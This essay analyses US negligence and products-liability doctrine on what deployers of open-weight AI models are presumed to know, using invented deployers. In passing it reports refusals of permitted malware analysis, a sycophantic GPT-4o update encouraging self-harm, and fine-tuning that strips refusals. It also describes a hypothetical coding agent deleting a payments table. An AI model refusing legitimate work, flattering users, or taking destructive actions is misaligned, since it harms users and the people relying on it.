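# What downstream deployers of open-weight models should be presumed to know about hazards

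## Open-weight models and who stands between the developer and the person harmed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and released its weights. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, for itself or for its own users, and it often has no dealings with the developer. When the model harms someone, the deployer may have neither built nor tested it. The deployer's legal position then depends a good deal on what it knew about the danger and what the law presumes it knew, because the developer and outside testers may have already described the danger publicly.

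### What a download includes and what it leaves behind

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. This falls short of "open source" in the strict sense, since developers usually don't release the training data or training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A typical download contains the weights, configuration files, a licence and a model card, which is the developer's own description of the model. Some developers add a technical report or a small separate classifier for screening prompts.

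A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, check who its customers are and withdraw the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how these controls fail once the weights are public. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off, and nobody can monitor use centrally. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the published weights, but later training can remove them, sometimes by accident.

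The difference is plainest when a developer needs to recall a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a fix works only where deployers install it. The developer also has no customer list, so it mostly does not know whom to notify, unlike a car maker that can write to registered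 owners about a faulty brake.

### From the developer to the bystander

A developer that publishes a mid-sized language model controls nearly everything about it until release, including the training data, the safeguards, the tests, the licence and the wording of the model card. It also holds test results that it may never publish. Z.AI used this control when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to an account by Tse and colleagues that Z.AI staff helped write, vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access and an online service followed, and the weights came last.

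A modifier then downloads the model and fine-tunes it, training it a little further on chosen examples such as school exercises. The modifier also compresses the model by storing each weight at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The modifier decides what to change, what to call the result and how much to write on the new model card. It can read whatever the developer published, but it cannot see unpublished tests and can rarely see the training data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that this limited access may leave modifiers unable to identify the risks of their own changes, while developers cannot predict every change that modifiers will make.

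The modifier uploads its version to a host. Some hosts are repositories that store weights, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, and others run models on their own servers and sell access. A repository can delist a model and can see its card and download count. A host that runs the model can also add filters and keep logs, so it recovers some of the control the developer gave up. However, some information is lost at this stage. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that use restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives.

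The deployer picks the model, writes its standing instructions and decides what it may access. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who places much of the danger in the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to run code or open files. The deployer also chooses this software. The deployer normally sees the host's page and the modifier's model card, and can reach the developer's card if the modifier has linked to it. Outside evaluations and red-team reports are also public, but the deployer has to look for them.

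End users control only what they type. They see the deployer's interface and perhaps its terms of use, which need not name the model. A bystander, such as someone whose records an agent exposes, has no control and sees no documents.

Some organisations hold more than one of these roles. Hugging Face is a host, but Hall reports that it also became a deployer in the summer of 2026, when it used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. It had first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

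### The documents that pass along the chain

Developers describe a model's uses, test results, limits and risks in its model card, but they also want people to use the model. The card's coverage can be thin. Casper and colleagues read the cards and technical reports of ten heavily downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only gpt-oss's developer reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with the weights.

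An outside evaluation is a test by someone other than the developer, such as a government institute or a research firm. It provides a check on the developer's model card. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' own results, by varying margins.

A red-team report describes deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully, through trick prompts or retraining. When the weights are open, testers can use the same public tools as an attacker, which makes the exercise more realistic. The report shows what a determined person can get the model to do, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter the same behaviour.

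### How many people use these models, and who can tell

Estimates of how much open-weight models are used depend heavily on where use is measured. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey-based report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, open models account for 19% of business usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. The share of usage is much higher on services that let software developers switch between models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens (units of text) passing through Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026, and Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter that month were open-weight. Customers of those services probably choose models based on price more than the average company does,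 so the 19% figure is likely more accurate for business as a whole.

Few of these users change the models themselves. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo survey of 400 American business decision-makers, reports that 10% of AI developers train models further, up from 6% in 2025. Of that 10%, 91% rely on outside partners to do it, so only about one in a hundred AI developers trains a model further without outside help.

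Tracing a particular model is harder than estimating the total. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, six times the figure of a year before. But Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so automated pipelines inflate the number, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people from its own copy adds only one. Technical methods do not yet solve the tracing problem. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, compression or merging can make current watermarks undetectable, and that mapping the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Comparing two specific models takes little computation, which can help a deployer who already suspects a link between them.

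The best look inside companies comes from an investigation in Congress. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, "but much of that use is hard to track". The two chairmen are campaigning for American alternatives, and their alarm deserves some discount. The company details are another matter, since they rest on documents and briefings from the companies themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives several of them:

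- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so no contract or invoice connects the two ends of the chain.
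- Anysphere built Composer 2, a coding model that it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list for buyers of the models inside a product. Without something like it, a careful buyer of Composer 2 could not have known whose model card to read.

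### Three invented deployers

Three imaginary organisations will serve as test cases for the legal rules.

The hospital uses an unmodified open-weight model for patient intake. Its IT department downloaded the weights from the developer's own page and runs them on hospital servers. The model asks patients about their symptoms and medicines, then writes a summary for the triage nurse. The hospital employs many clinical experts but nobody who has trained a language model. Because the model is unmodified, everything the developer and outside testers have published about it applies to the hospital's copy.

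The homework firm has three staff and sells a chatbot to families with children aged 11 to 16. It rents the model from a host. The modifier, who uses a pseudonym, fine-tuned a well-known model on school exercises and compressed it, and the host's catalogue lists the result under a name the modifier made up. The model's page has four lines of text and a link to the original. No one has published a test of the modified model.

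The bank runs GLM-5.3 as a coding agent on internal systems, where it reads source code, writes changes and executes commands. The bank's security staff read vulnerability bulletins as part of their job, and the bank chose a model whose hacking ability outside testers have examined closely.

### Four ways for harm to happen

Tse and colleagues divide the risks of open weights into accidents and misuse. Liability also depends on who was hurt and whose act caused the harm, so adding these distinctions gives four hazards.

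A model's failure can hurt the deployer's users, as when the hospital's model leaves chest pain out of a summary and the patient waits three hours. It can also hurt outsiders. At the bank, the model's users are the programmers, so when the agent deletes a payments table, the victims are account holders who never used the model and may not know it exists.

Misuse by the deployer's users is different because a person intends the result. Suppose a pupil gets the homework chatbot to write a campaign of abuse against a classmate. The model did what the pupil asked, and the complaint against the firm is that it should have expected such misuse and made it harder.

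Finally, the deployer itself may misuse the model. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 used an open-source penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. There is little need to presume knowledge in such a case, because a person who sets out to break into a bank knows what the tool is for. Presumed knowledge matters for the other three hazards, where the deployer meant no harm and can honestly say that nobody told it about the hazard.

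### Where knowledge enters a negligence claim

Negligence is the branch of common law under which people who carelessly injure others must compensate them. The injured person must prove the long-established elements of duty, breach, causation and harm. How negligence applies to open-weight models is unsettled. One option Williams and colleagues list for policymakers is to clarify the position of modifiers in tort law, the wider body of law on civil wrongs. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for maliciously modified models as an open question.

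Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. Courts commonly ask whether someone in the defendant's position could have foreseen injury to people like the claimant, so knowledge already matters here. The hospital plainly owes a duty to its patients. Outsiders who lose only money have a weaker claim, because courts are reluctant to find a duty of care for purely financial loss unless the parties already have a special relationship.

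Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and this is where knowledge does most of its work. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the sum, but it shows what a published test result can change. Say the hospital handles 50,000 intakes a year and believes that the model drops an important symptom once in 10,000. One such omission in a hundred leads to an injury costing $500,000. The expected loss is then $25,000 a year, and a reasonable hospital could decline to spend $40,000 on a second check by a nurse. Now suppose that an outside evaluation, which the hospital never read, had put the rate at one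 in 1,000. The expected loss becomes $250,000, and skipping the check looks careless. The model and the patients are the same in both versions. The whole case turns on which value of P the court holds the hospital to.

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The factual question is whether the injury would have happened anyway. If the hospital ignored a model card that contained nothing about dropped symptoms, ignoring it did not cause the injury, because reading the card would not have prevented it. The legal question is whether the defendant should have foreseen that kind of harm. A user's deliberate misuse can break the link between the deployer's carelessness and the injury, but usually not if a reasonable deployer would have expected that sort of misuse. The homework firm will want to argue that no one could have predicted what the pupil did, but that argument would be hard to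 win if a published red-team report had described the same trick.

The last element is harm to the claimant. The deployer's state of mind has no bearing on whether harm occurred, but it can affect the damages owed. In many American states, a defendant who actually knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway may owe punitive damages on top of compensation, while one who merely should have known generally will not.

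## What it means that someone should have known

American judges often write that a defendant "knew or should have known" of a danger. The phrase covers several levels of knowledge, and a claimant needs different evidence for each. The examples below all concern the tendency of the hospital's intake model to leave out symptoms.

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the fact itself | The IT manager has read that the model drops symptoms. |
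| Reason to know | Facts already in hand from which a reasonable person would infer it | The manager has seen six summaries this month with chest pain missing. |
| Inquiry notice | Facts suspicious enough to call for a search | The manager sees a headline about omissions in AI medical summaries and reads no further. |
| Should know | A duty to find out, with or without a clue | Nobody has noticed anything odd, but a careful hospital would have read the model card first. |
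| Imputed knowledge | Knowledge held by an employee whose job is to act on it or report it | The engineer who installed the model read the warning, and the directors never saw it. |
| Wilful blindness | A strong suspicion, plus deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | The manager suspects omissions and forbids the test that would show them. |

Much of this vocabulary comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It does not bind courts. In *Barsness v. General Diesel & Equipment Co.* (1986), the North Dakota Supreme Court declined to "adopt" a section of it, because judges are not legislators, but continued to cite it as an authoritative outline.

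### Facts in hand and facts one has to look for

Section 12 of the Restatement distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know". A person has reason to know a fact if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it, or to act as though it were true. "Should know" applies to people who owe somebody else a duty to find out.

The Montana Supreme Court applied this difference in *Knapton Ex Rel. E.K. v. Monk* (2015). A tenant's dog bit a girl in her own back yard, less than three months after biting her older sister, and their father sued the landlord. The landlord inspected the house two or three times a month, but the dogs had been affectionate with her, and there was no evidence that anyone had told her about the first bite. The father argued that she should have known. The court held that a landlord is liable only if she had reason to know, and he lost without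 a trial. If she had owed a duty to find out, she would probably have been liable, because she could have learned about the first bite by asking the neighbours.

Reason to know still covers much more than actual knowledge. In *John B. v. Superior Court* (2006), a wife accused her husband of infecting her with HIV. The California Supreme Court held that liability extends at least to people who have reason to know of their infection from all the circumstances, so a defendant cannot avoid it merely because he never tested positive.

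Inquiry notice starts from a clue. Under a classic statement of the rule in *Zdunek v. Thomas* (Wisconsin, 1934), someone who has been put on inquiry and fails to inquire is "chargeable with all the facts which, by proper inquiry, he might have ascertained". The rule applies only if the means of finding out are at hand.

Whether "reason to know" includes that further search depends on the field. CLM's *Unfair Standard?* (2014), an article for insurers and lawyers who defend school districts, relies on a California Supreme Court case (2007) to argue that it does not. The statute in that case, on child abuse claims, covered defendants who "knew or had reason to know, or was otherwise on notice". The article also describes a 1997 decision in favour of a hairdressing school whose teacher had molested a child. The court considered the earlier signs, such as an unusually long handshake, ambiguous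 at worst. By that standard, one garbled intake summary would not give the hospital reason to know of a pattern.

The writers have clients to protect, and other courts use the words more loosely. In *Barsness*, the rule required that a crane supplier know or have "reason to know" of an operator's inexperience, yet the court asked the jury to decide whether the supplier "knew or should have known". A deployer therefore can't rely only on the phrase a court uses and has to check whether the court expected the defendant to investigate.

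### Whose knowledge counts, and the advantage of not looking

A company knows things only through its people. According to the treatise chapter *Of Notice To An Agent Part 2*, the usual reason for treating an employer as knowing what an employee knows is that the employee has a duty to pass the information on, and the law presumes that he did. The presumption does not apply where the employee ought to keep the information to himself, for example because he learned it in confidence elsewhere.

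Minnesota's trust code, in a section headed *Knowledge*, adds a second way for an organisation to know something. An organisation knows a fact about a trust once the information reaches an employee responsible for acting for the trust, or once it would have reached that employee if the organisation had used reasonable diligence. Reasonable diligence means having sensible procedures for passing information along. The section is about trusts, but the idea fits the bank well. If the bank's security staff learn of a vulnerability from a bulletin on Monday, the bank probably knows about it on Monday, even if the team running the coding agent doesn't hear until Friday. There is a much weaker case for saying that a hospital knows what one of its nurses reads about language models at home.

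Wilful blindness covers people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid learning it. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. Under the court's test, a person is treated as having actual knowledge of a fact if they believe it is highly probable and act deliberately to avoid confirming it. A deployer who simply doesn't get round to reading the model card does not meet this test.

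*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) predicts that liability will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Deployers would be similarly tempted to avoid reading about hazards if courts counted only what they had actually read. A "should know" standard removes most of that incentive, because a deployer is responsible for a report it should have read, whether or not anyone opened it.

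### The minimum everyone is supposed to know

Section 289 of the Restatement requires a person to recognise risks with the attention, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgment of a reasonable person, plus any superior abilities they have. Section 290 requires them to know, at a minimum, how people, animals and things ordinarily behave, so far as this is common knowledge in their time and community, and the laws and customs likely to affect what others do.

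A court could now probably treat it as common knowledge that chatbots sometimes invent things. It would be hard to justify treating the effects of compression on a model's trained refusals the same way. But if the bank's security team knows about those effects, that knowledge counts against the bank under section 289.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) Torts* keeps this upward adjustment in its section on "Knowledge and Skills". Beginners generally get no matching reduction. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) applies the point to people who build models, so an unpaid hobbyist must know whatever a reasonably prudent AI modeler would know, and ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. But Choi would also fit the standard to the role. A modeler might need the equivalent of a doctorate, while someone cleaning training data might need only a high school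 or college education. For deployers, a lot therefore depends on the comparison group. The homework firm looks badly informed next to other software companies but may look normal next to other small tutoring businesses.

### Three kinds of presumption

Suppose the injured patient wants to prove that the hospital's IT manager had read the model card, and the only evidence is that the card was on the download page.

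If the law only permits the inference, the jury may conclude from this that he read it, or may decline to, and the burden of persuasion stays with the patient throughout. *Barsness* shows how little evidence can be enough to support such an inference. A church had leased a crane, a church member with limited experience operated it, and a worker fell about thirty-five feet. The lease required an experienced operator, a term the supplier did not normally include. The supplier offered the clause as a defence, but the court thought a jury could infer from it that the supplier was worried about this particular operator.

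A rebuttable presumption is stronger. Once the patient proves that the card was on the page, the jury must find that the manager read it unless the hospital produces evidence that he didn't, such as a log of an automated script fetching the weights. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the default in federal civil cases, the hospital only has to produce such evidence, and the patient must still persuade the jury. Some state presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion, so the hospital loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

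Under a conclusive presumption, the law treats the manager as having read the card, and no evidence, including the log, can change that. The familiar example is the maxim that everyone knows the law. McKean, in *The Presumption of Legal Knowledge*, objected to treating the maxim as conclusive, arguing that judges could then be impeached whenever a higher court reversed them on a point of law.

Even a successful rebuttal may not help the hospital much. The log proves that the manager did not read the card, which matters for punitive damages, but it does not show that a careful hospital would have left the card unread.

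For inquiry notice, the burden of proof can fall on the person who had reason to investigate. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery*, a patient sued a medical device maker after the usual deadline. The California Supreme Court held that the time to sue runs from when a patient has reason to suspect an injury and a wrongful cause, unless she pleads and proves that a reasonable investigation at that time would have revealed no factual basis for the claim. *Fox* concerned a claimant's deadline rather than a defendant's carelessness, but by analogy, a deployer that ignored a warning sign would have to prove that investigating it would not have revealed the hazard.

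### Why manufacturers have to know what experts know

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He later died of asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer. In the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), six manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. An expert witness testified that there were "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects before 1935. The manufacturers' own expert agreed that the danger of asbestosis was rather common knowledge in the 1930s.

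The court upheld the verdict against them and held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with the science, and the law presumes it knows the findings. It must also test its own product, in proportion to the danger, and may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". None of the six manufacturers had ever tested how its insulation affected the people installing it.

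This presumption is close to conclusive. A manufacturer gains nothing by proving that nobody in the company read medical journals. It can still argue that the knowledge did not exist yet. The California Supreme Court allowed asbestos makers to present evidence of the state of the art for that purpose in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991).

Manufacturers are presumed to know more than users because they choose the materials and can study them before anyone gets hurt. Borel knew the asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates told one another that it dissolved in the lungs, and the court did not expect him to have read the scientific journals.

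A deployer falls somewhere between the two. The hospital did not choose the training data and cannot see the developer's unpublished tests, so most of the reasons for the expert standard don't apply to it. But it can test the model on its own intake forms, which its patients cannot do. It seems reasonable to hold the hospital to a clinician's knowledge of what happens when chest pain goes unrecorded, and to a careful buyer's knowledge of language models. The sophisticated-user rule, which presumes knowledge from a person's trade, develops the idea of holding the hospital to a clinician's knowledge.

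The case for the full expert standard is stronger against a deployer that sells the model as its own. Under section 400 of the Restatement, a company that puts out another's product as its own is liable as though it had made it. Composer 2, which Anysphere built on a Moonshot AI base model and sold under its own name, would be a natural candidate. But a court would first have to accept that a model is a product, which Choi describes as an open question.

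### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, around midnight in fair weather. The next day a gale sank two of the barges. A weather station at Arlington had been broadcasting forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had gone into shelter after receiving the morning forecast or its equivalent. The only radios on the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* belonged to the masters personally, and neither was working.

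In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, rejected a tug owner's excuse that only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. He wrote that what people in a trade usually do is often good evidence of what is prudent, but an entire trade can be too slow to adopt useful new equipment. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and the only way to learn of some dangers. Hand didn't need to go that far, because some tugs had radios and others didn't, so there was no settled custom either way. Courts have still followed the broader principle.

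The tug owner resembles a deployer much more than the asbestos makers do. It had no part in making the forecast, which the station broadcast free to the public. If most deployers never look at outside evaluations, that habit alone won't protect them under *The T.J. Hooper*. Choi takes the same view of AI modelers who follow the standards of a lagging industry, though he would not expect them to use cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice.

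Choi also sees a case for the opposite approach. Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and he suggests this could suit AI while practices are changing so quickly. It would suit deployers poorly, because they include hospitals, banks and three-person firms, which have no shared training and no obvious customs for courts to defer to. The tugboat comparison has a more serious problem, which is that the masters needed only one radio tuned to one station, while information about a model is scattered over model cards, technical reports, institute websites and research papers. The analysis therefore has to include the effort of finding it.

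### When looking is worth the cost

The Hand formula extends naturally to the search for information. A deployer should search when

C < p × q × L

where C is the cost of searching, p the chance that the search reveals a hazard, q the chance that knowing about the hazard prevents the harm, and L the expected loss if the hazard stays hidden. The link between knowledge and reasonable care isn't peculiar to accidents. O'Gorman (2014), in *Contract Law and the Hand Formula*, traces much of contract liability under "reason to know" rules to a failure to take reasonable care.

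Suppose reading the model card and the main outside tests costs the hospital $1,000 in staff time. Suppose also that reading them has a 2% chance of revealing a serious hazard, that knowing about the hazard has a 50% chance of preventing the harm, and that the harm would cost $500,000 (two years of losses at the one-in-1,000 omission rate used earlier). The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $5,000, which is more than the $1,000 cost, so the hospital should read them.

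Acting on the information also costs money. If the remedy is a nurse's second check at $40,000 a year, the hospital would spend $80,000 over the two years if it found the hazard. The expected benefit falls to 0.02 × ($250,000 − $80,000) = $3,400, which still justifies the reading.

Now take an in-house test that costs $50,000. With the same odds and the same loss it is a bad buy, at ten times its expected benefit. It becomes worthwhile in several situations:

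- The loss at stake exceeds $5 million, with the odds unchanged. A group of twelve similar hospitals sharing one test would have $6 million at stake and an expected benefit of $60,000.
- The test is much more likely to find something. At a $500,000 loss, p × q has to exceed 10%, so with q at 50% the chance of finding a hazard must be above 20%.
- The hospital already has a clue. If a nurse's complaint raises the chance of a real hazard to 25%, the test is worth $62,500.

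The nurse's complaint is a numerical example of inquiry notice. It raises the chance that the test will find something without changing the test's price.

Spending $50,000 on testing might ruin the homework firm. The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm to other people, regardless of what the firm can afford. But the firm could spend less by renting an unmodified model that others have already tested.

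Nobody knows p precisely in advance, and a jury will estimate it after a child or a patient has been hurt. The CLM article warns that jurors in abuse cases can slide from "should have known" into something like strict liability, where the defendant pays regardless of fault. That worry is fair, even though it comes from defence lawyers. The arithmetic helps a little, provided that C is the cost of the whole search. Reading the relevant paragraph takes two minutes once a lawyer has found it, but the hospital would have had to find it among everything else it might have read.

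### Nobody reads everything

If publication alone counted as notice, every deployer would be responsible for knowing every paper, blog post and forum thread about its model, which is more than any organisation could read.

The English Court of Appeal considered a medical version of this in 1953. Six months before an operation at Charing Cross Hospital left a patient paralysed, a report in *The Lancet* had suggested that the procedure was likely to cause such paralysis. The court rejected the claim because doctors cannot be expected to read every article in the medical press, but added that ignoring a series of warnings could well be evidence of negligence.

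The objection is right about publication alone, but it does not help a deployer much, because a court can ask what a search would have found with reasonable effort. The answer depends on the features of the particular document.

The effort needed to find information about a model's hazards depends partly on where it was posted. A model card is usually stored alongside the weights, so a hospital running the model may well have a copy on its own server. A deployer can find an evaluation on a government institute's website by searching for the model's name. Official security alerts also take little effort to follow for a company that already monitors them, as a bank might. A conference paper that tested a related model and mentions this one only in an appendix is hard to find, and missing it would usually be excusable.

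How specific and reliable the document is affects p and q. The Arlington morning forecast was for "increasing" winds, and Hand doubted that this alone would have sent the other tows into shelter. The evening forecast was for winds "fresh to strong", and he concluded that prudent masters who received it would have gone in. A statement that a model "may produce inaccurate output" is weaker than the morning forecast. The hospital could act on a finding that the model omits one reported symptom in 1,000 from intake summaries.

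Reassuring documents need the same scrutiny. The asbestos makers relied on a 1945 survey of naval shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers examined had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. The survey also warned about long exposure. An expert manufacturer should have noticed that most of the workers had not been exposed long enough for the disease to show. It would be harsh to expect the same of a hospital IT department reading a benchmark table, unless the test's limits were stated plainly next to the score.

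Greater severity raises L, which can justify looking in unlikely places. Suppose a $1,000 search through obscure papers has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a hazard, and knowing about the hazard would prevent the harm half the time. For the hospital, with $500,000 at stake, the search is worth $250, so the hospital can reasonably skip it. At the bank, where a coding agent with access to payment systems might cause a $50 million loss, the same search is worth $25,000.

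## The duty to warn and whether a model card meets it

A deployer can learn from a model card only what the developer chose to put in it. The duty to warn limits that choice by legally requiring a supplier to tell others about dangers it knows or should know of. A developer that stays silent may have to pay for the resulting harm. But a proper warning puts the deployer in a harder position, because a comment to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and follow it.

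### Who has to warn, and about what

The classic rule is section 388 of the Restatement (Second), which the court quoted in *Ellis v. Moore*. It applies to anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable thing, for someone else to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it

- knows or has reason to know that the thing is dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, for its intended use,
- has no reason to believe that the users will realise this, and
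- fails to take reasonable care to inform them.

The duty to inform covers more than known defects. Under the first Restatement's version, which appears in *Keyes v. Konald*, the supplier must tell users about the dangerous condition or "the facts which make it likely to be so". A developer that isn't sure its model will fail in a hospital still has to pass on facts suggesting it will, such as a poor score on a test of summarising medical conversations.

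Section 388 covers people who use a product and people endangered by its probable use. This includes the hospital's patients, even though they never see the model card. It does not include the bank's account holders, because their loss is financial and the section covers only physical harm.

"Reason to know" has the same narrow meaning here as in the Montana dog-bite case, so a developer who has no facts suggesting a danger could satisfy section 388 without running any tests. Under section 392, a supplier who provides a thing for use in the supplier's own business is also liable if it failed to warn because it took too little care to discover the danger. The usual example is a ladder that a building owner lends to a contractor, and a published model does not obviously fit that category.

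The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a missing warning as a product defect. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of teaching materials, lists manufacturing and design defects as the other two categories. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting those instructions or warnings makes it not reasonably safe. A commercial distributor can't defend itself by saying it never looked for a risk it could have foreseen.

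In practice, this comes close to ordinary negligence. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* concludes that it no longer seems possible to deny that negligence principles control failure-to-warn cases in Minnesota. So the choice between products liability and negligence affects who must warn more than what the warning must contain. Products liability applies to every commercial seller in the chain, which could include the homework firm as well as the developer.

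### Dangers too obvious to mention

Suppliers generally have no duty to warn of obvious dangers, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett notes in a history of the subject. For example, a manufacturer doesn't have to warn buyers that a kitchen knife is sharp.

With language models, the difficulty is deciding how precisely to describe the danger. Most adults probably know that chatbots make mistakes, but far fewer would guess that a model which summarises short conversations accurately starts leaving out symptoms when a patient lists many. The asbestos case supports treating these as different dangers. Clarence Borel knew that the dust was bad for him, but the manufacturers still had to warn him how serious the disease was. By the same reasoning, a developer that has measured a particular failure can't rely on the public knowing that AI is fallible in general.

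If a danger is so obvious that the developer need not warn of it, the deployer should already know about it. The bank's programmers, for example, would not need a model card to know that an agent with permission to delete a table might delete one, so the bank would struggle to claim that it was unaware of the danger.

### What makes a warning adequate

Courts ask whether a warning is prominent enough to notice, clear enough to understand and strong enough for the danger. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a fourteen-month-old died after swallowing furniture polish. The bottle carried a note that the polish "may be harmful if swallowed", in small type below the directions for use. The Fourth Circuit upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because a jury could find the note too easy to miss and too mild for a liquid that could kill a small child.

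Adding a warning imposes little burden (B in the Hand formula is close to zero), so, as Open Casebook points out, leaving one out can look negligent even if it would have prevented only a modest number of injuries. But too many warnings can confuse people or teach them to ignore them all. An extra line on a model card takes the developer almost no effort to type, but it draws attention away from the other lines.

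A precise warning also requires a test, and tests can be expensive. But once a developer has the result, publishing it costs very little, so the developer would struggle to explain to a jury why a known failure rate was missing from the card. A good warning also doesn't excuse a bad design. Under the Third Restatement, a manufacturer that could reasonably have made the product safer should do that instead of warning about the danger.

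### Does the duty apply to weights that cost nothing?

Under its official comments, Section 388 covers donors and lenders as well as sellers, so a neighbour who lends out a chainsaw knowing that its brake is faulty has to warn the borrower about it.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, thinks openness should not decide liability at all. He describes a tacit belief that the open-source label brings automatic immunity, which has led critics to focus on disputing whether open AI models deserve the label. He traces this supposed exemption back to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected hospitals and other charities from negligence suits until courts largely abandoned it. Giving away a model may be generous and very useful to the public, but he argues that this does not outweigh the usual reasons for requiring care.

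His earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares donated code with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's charitable motive did not affect liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. The federal Bill Emerson Act of 1996, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. A similar statute for model weights would help a developer that overlooked a hazard much more than it would help one that measured the hazard and kept it off the card.

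Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of products liability, which covers businesses that sell or commercially distribute products. He imagines a teenager who downloads an open model and harms himself after it encourages him to, where the developer had failed to test properly for such behaviour. Products liability arguably applies if the developer released the weights for commercial advantage, for instance to increase demand for something else it sells, but almost certainly doesn't if it had no commercial motive. Negligence covers both cases, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care.

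Whether a model is a product remains open, although in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida accepted that a chatbot was one. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey expect that no single liability regime will suit every use of AI.

Courts could extend products liability to cover free releases with no commercial motive. Ramakrishnan is wary of this, partly because of its effect on small deployers. Suppose a hobbyist builds a free model into a free app, and the model gives dangerous information to users who have shown clear signs of suicidal intent. Products liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so if the developer's free release counted as distribution, the hobbyist's app would presumably count too. The hobbyist would then be liable for the model's defect no matter how careful he had been, whereas in negligence his liability would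 depend on what he should have known and done.

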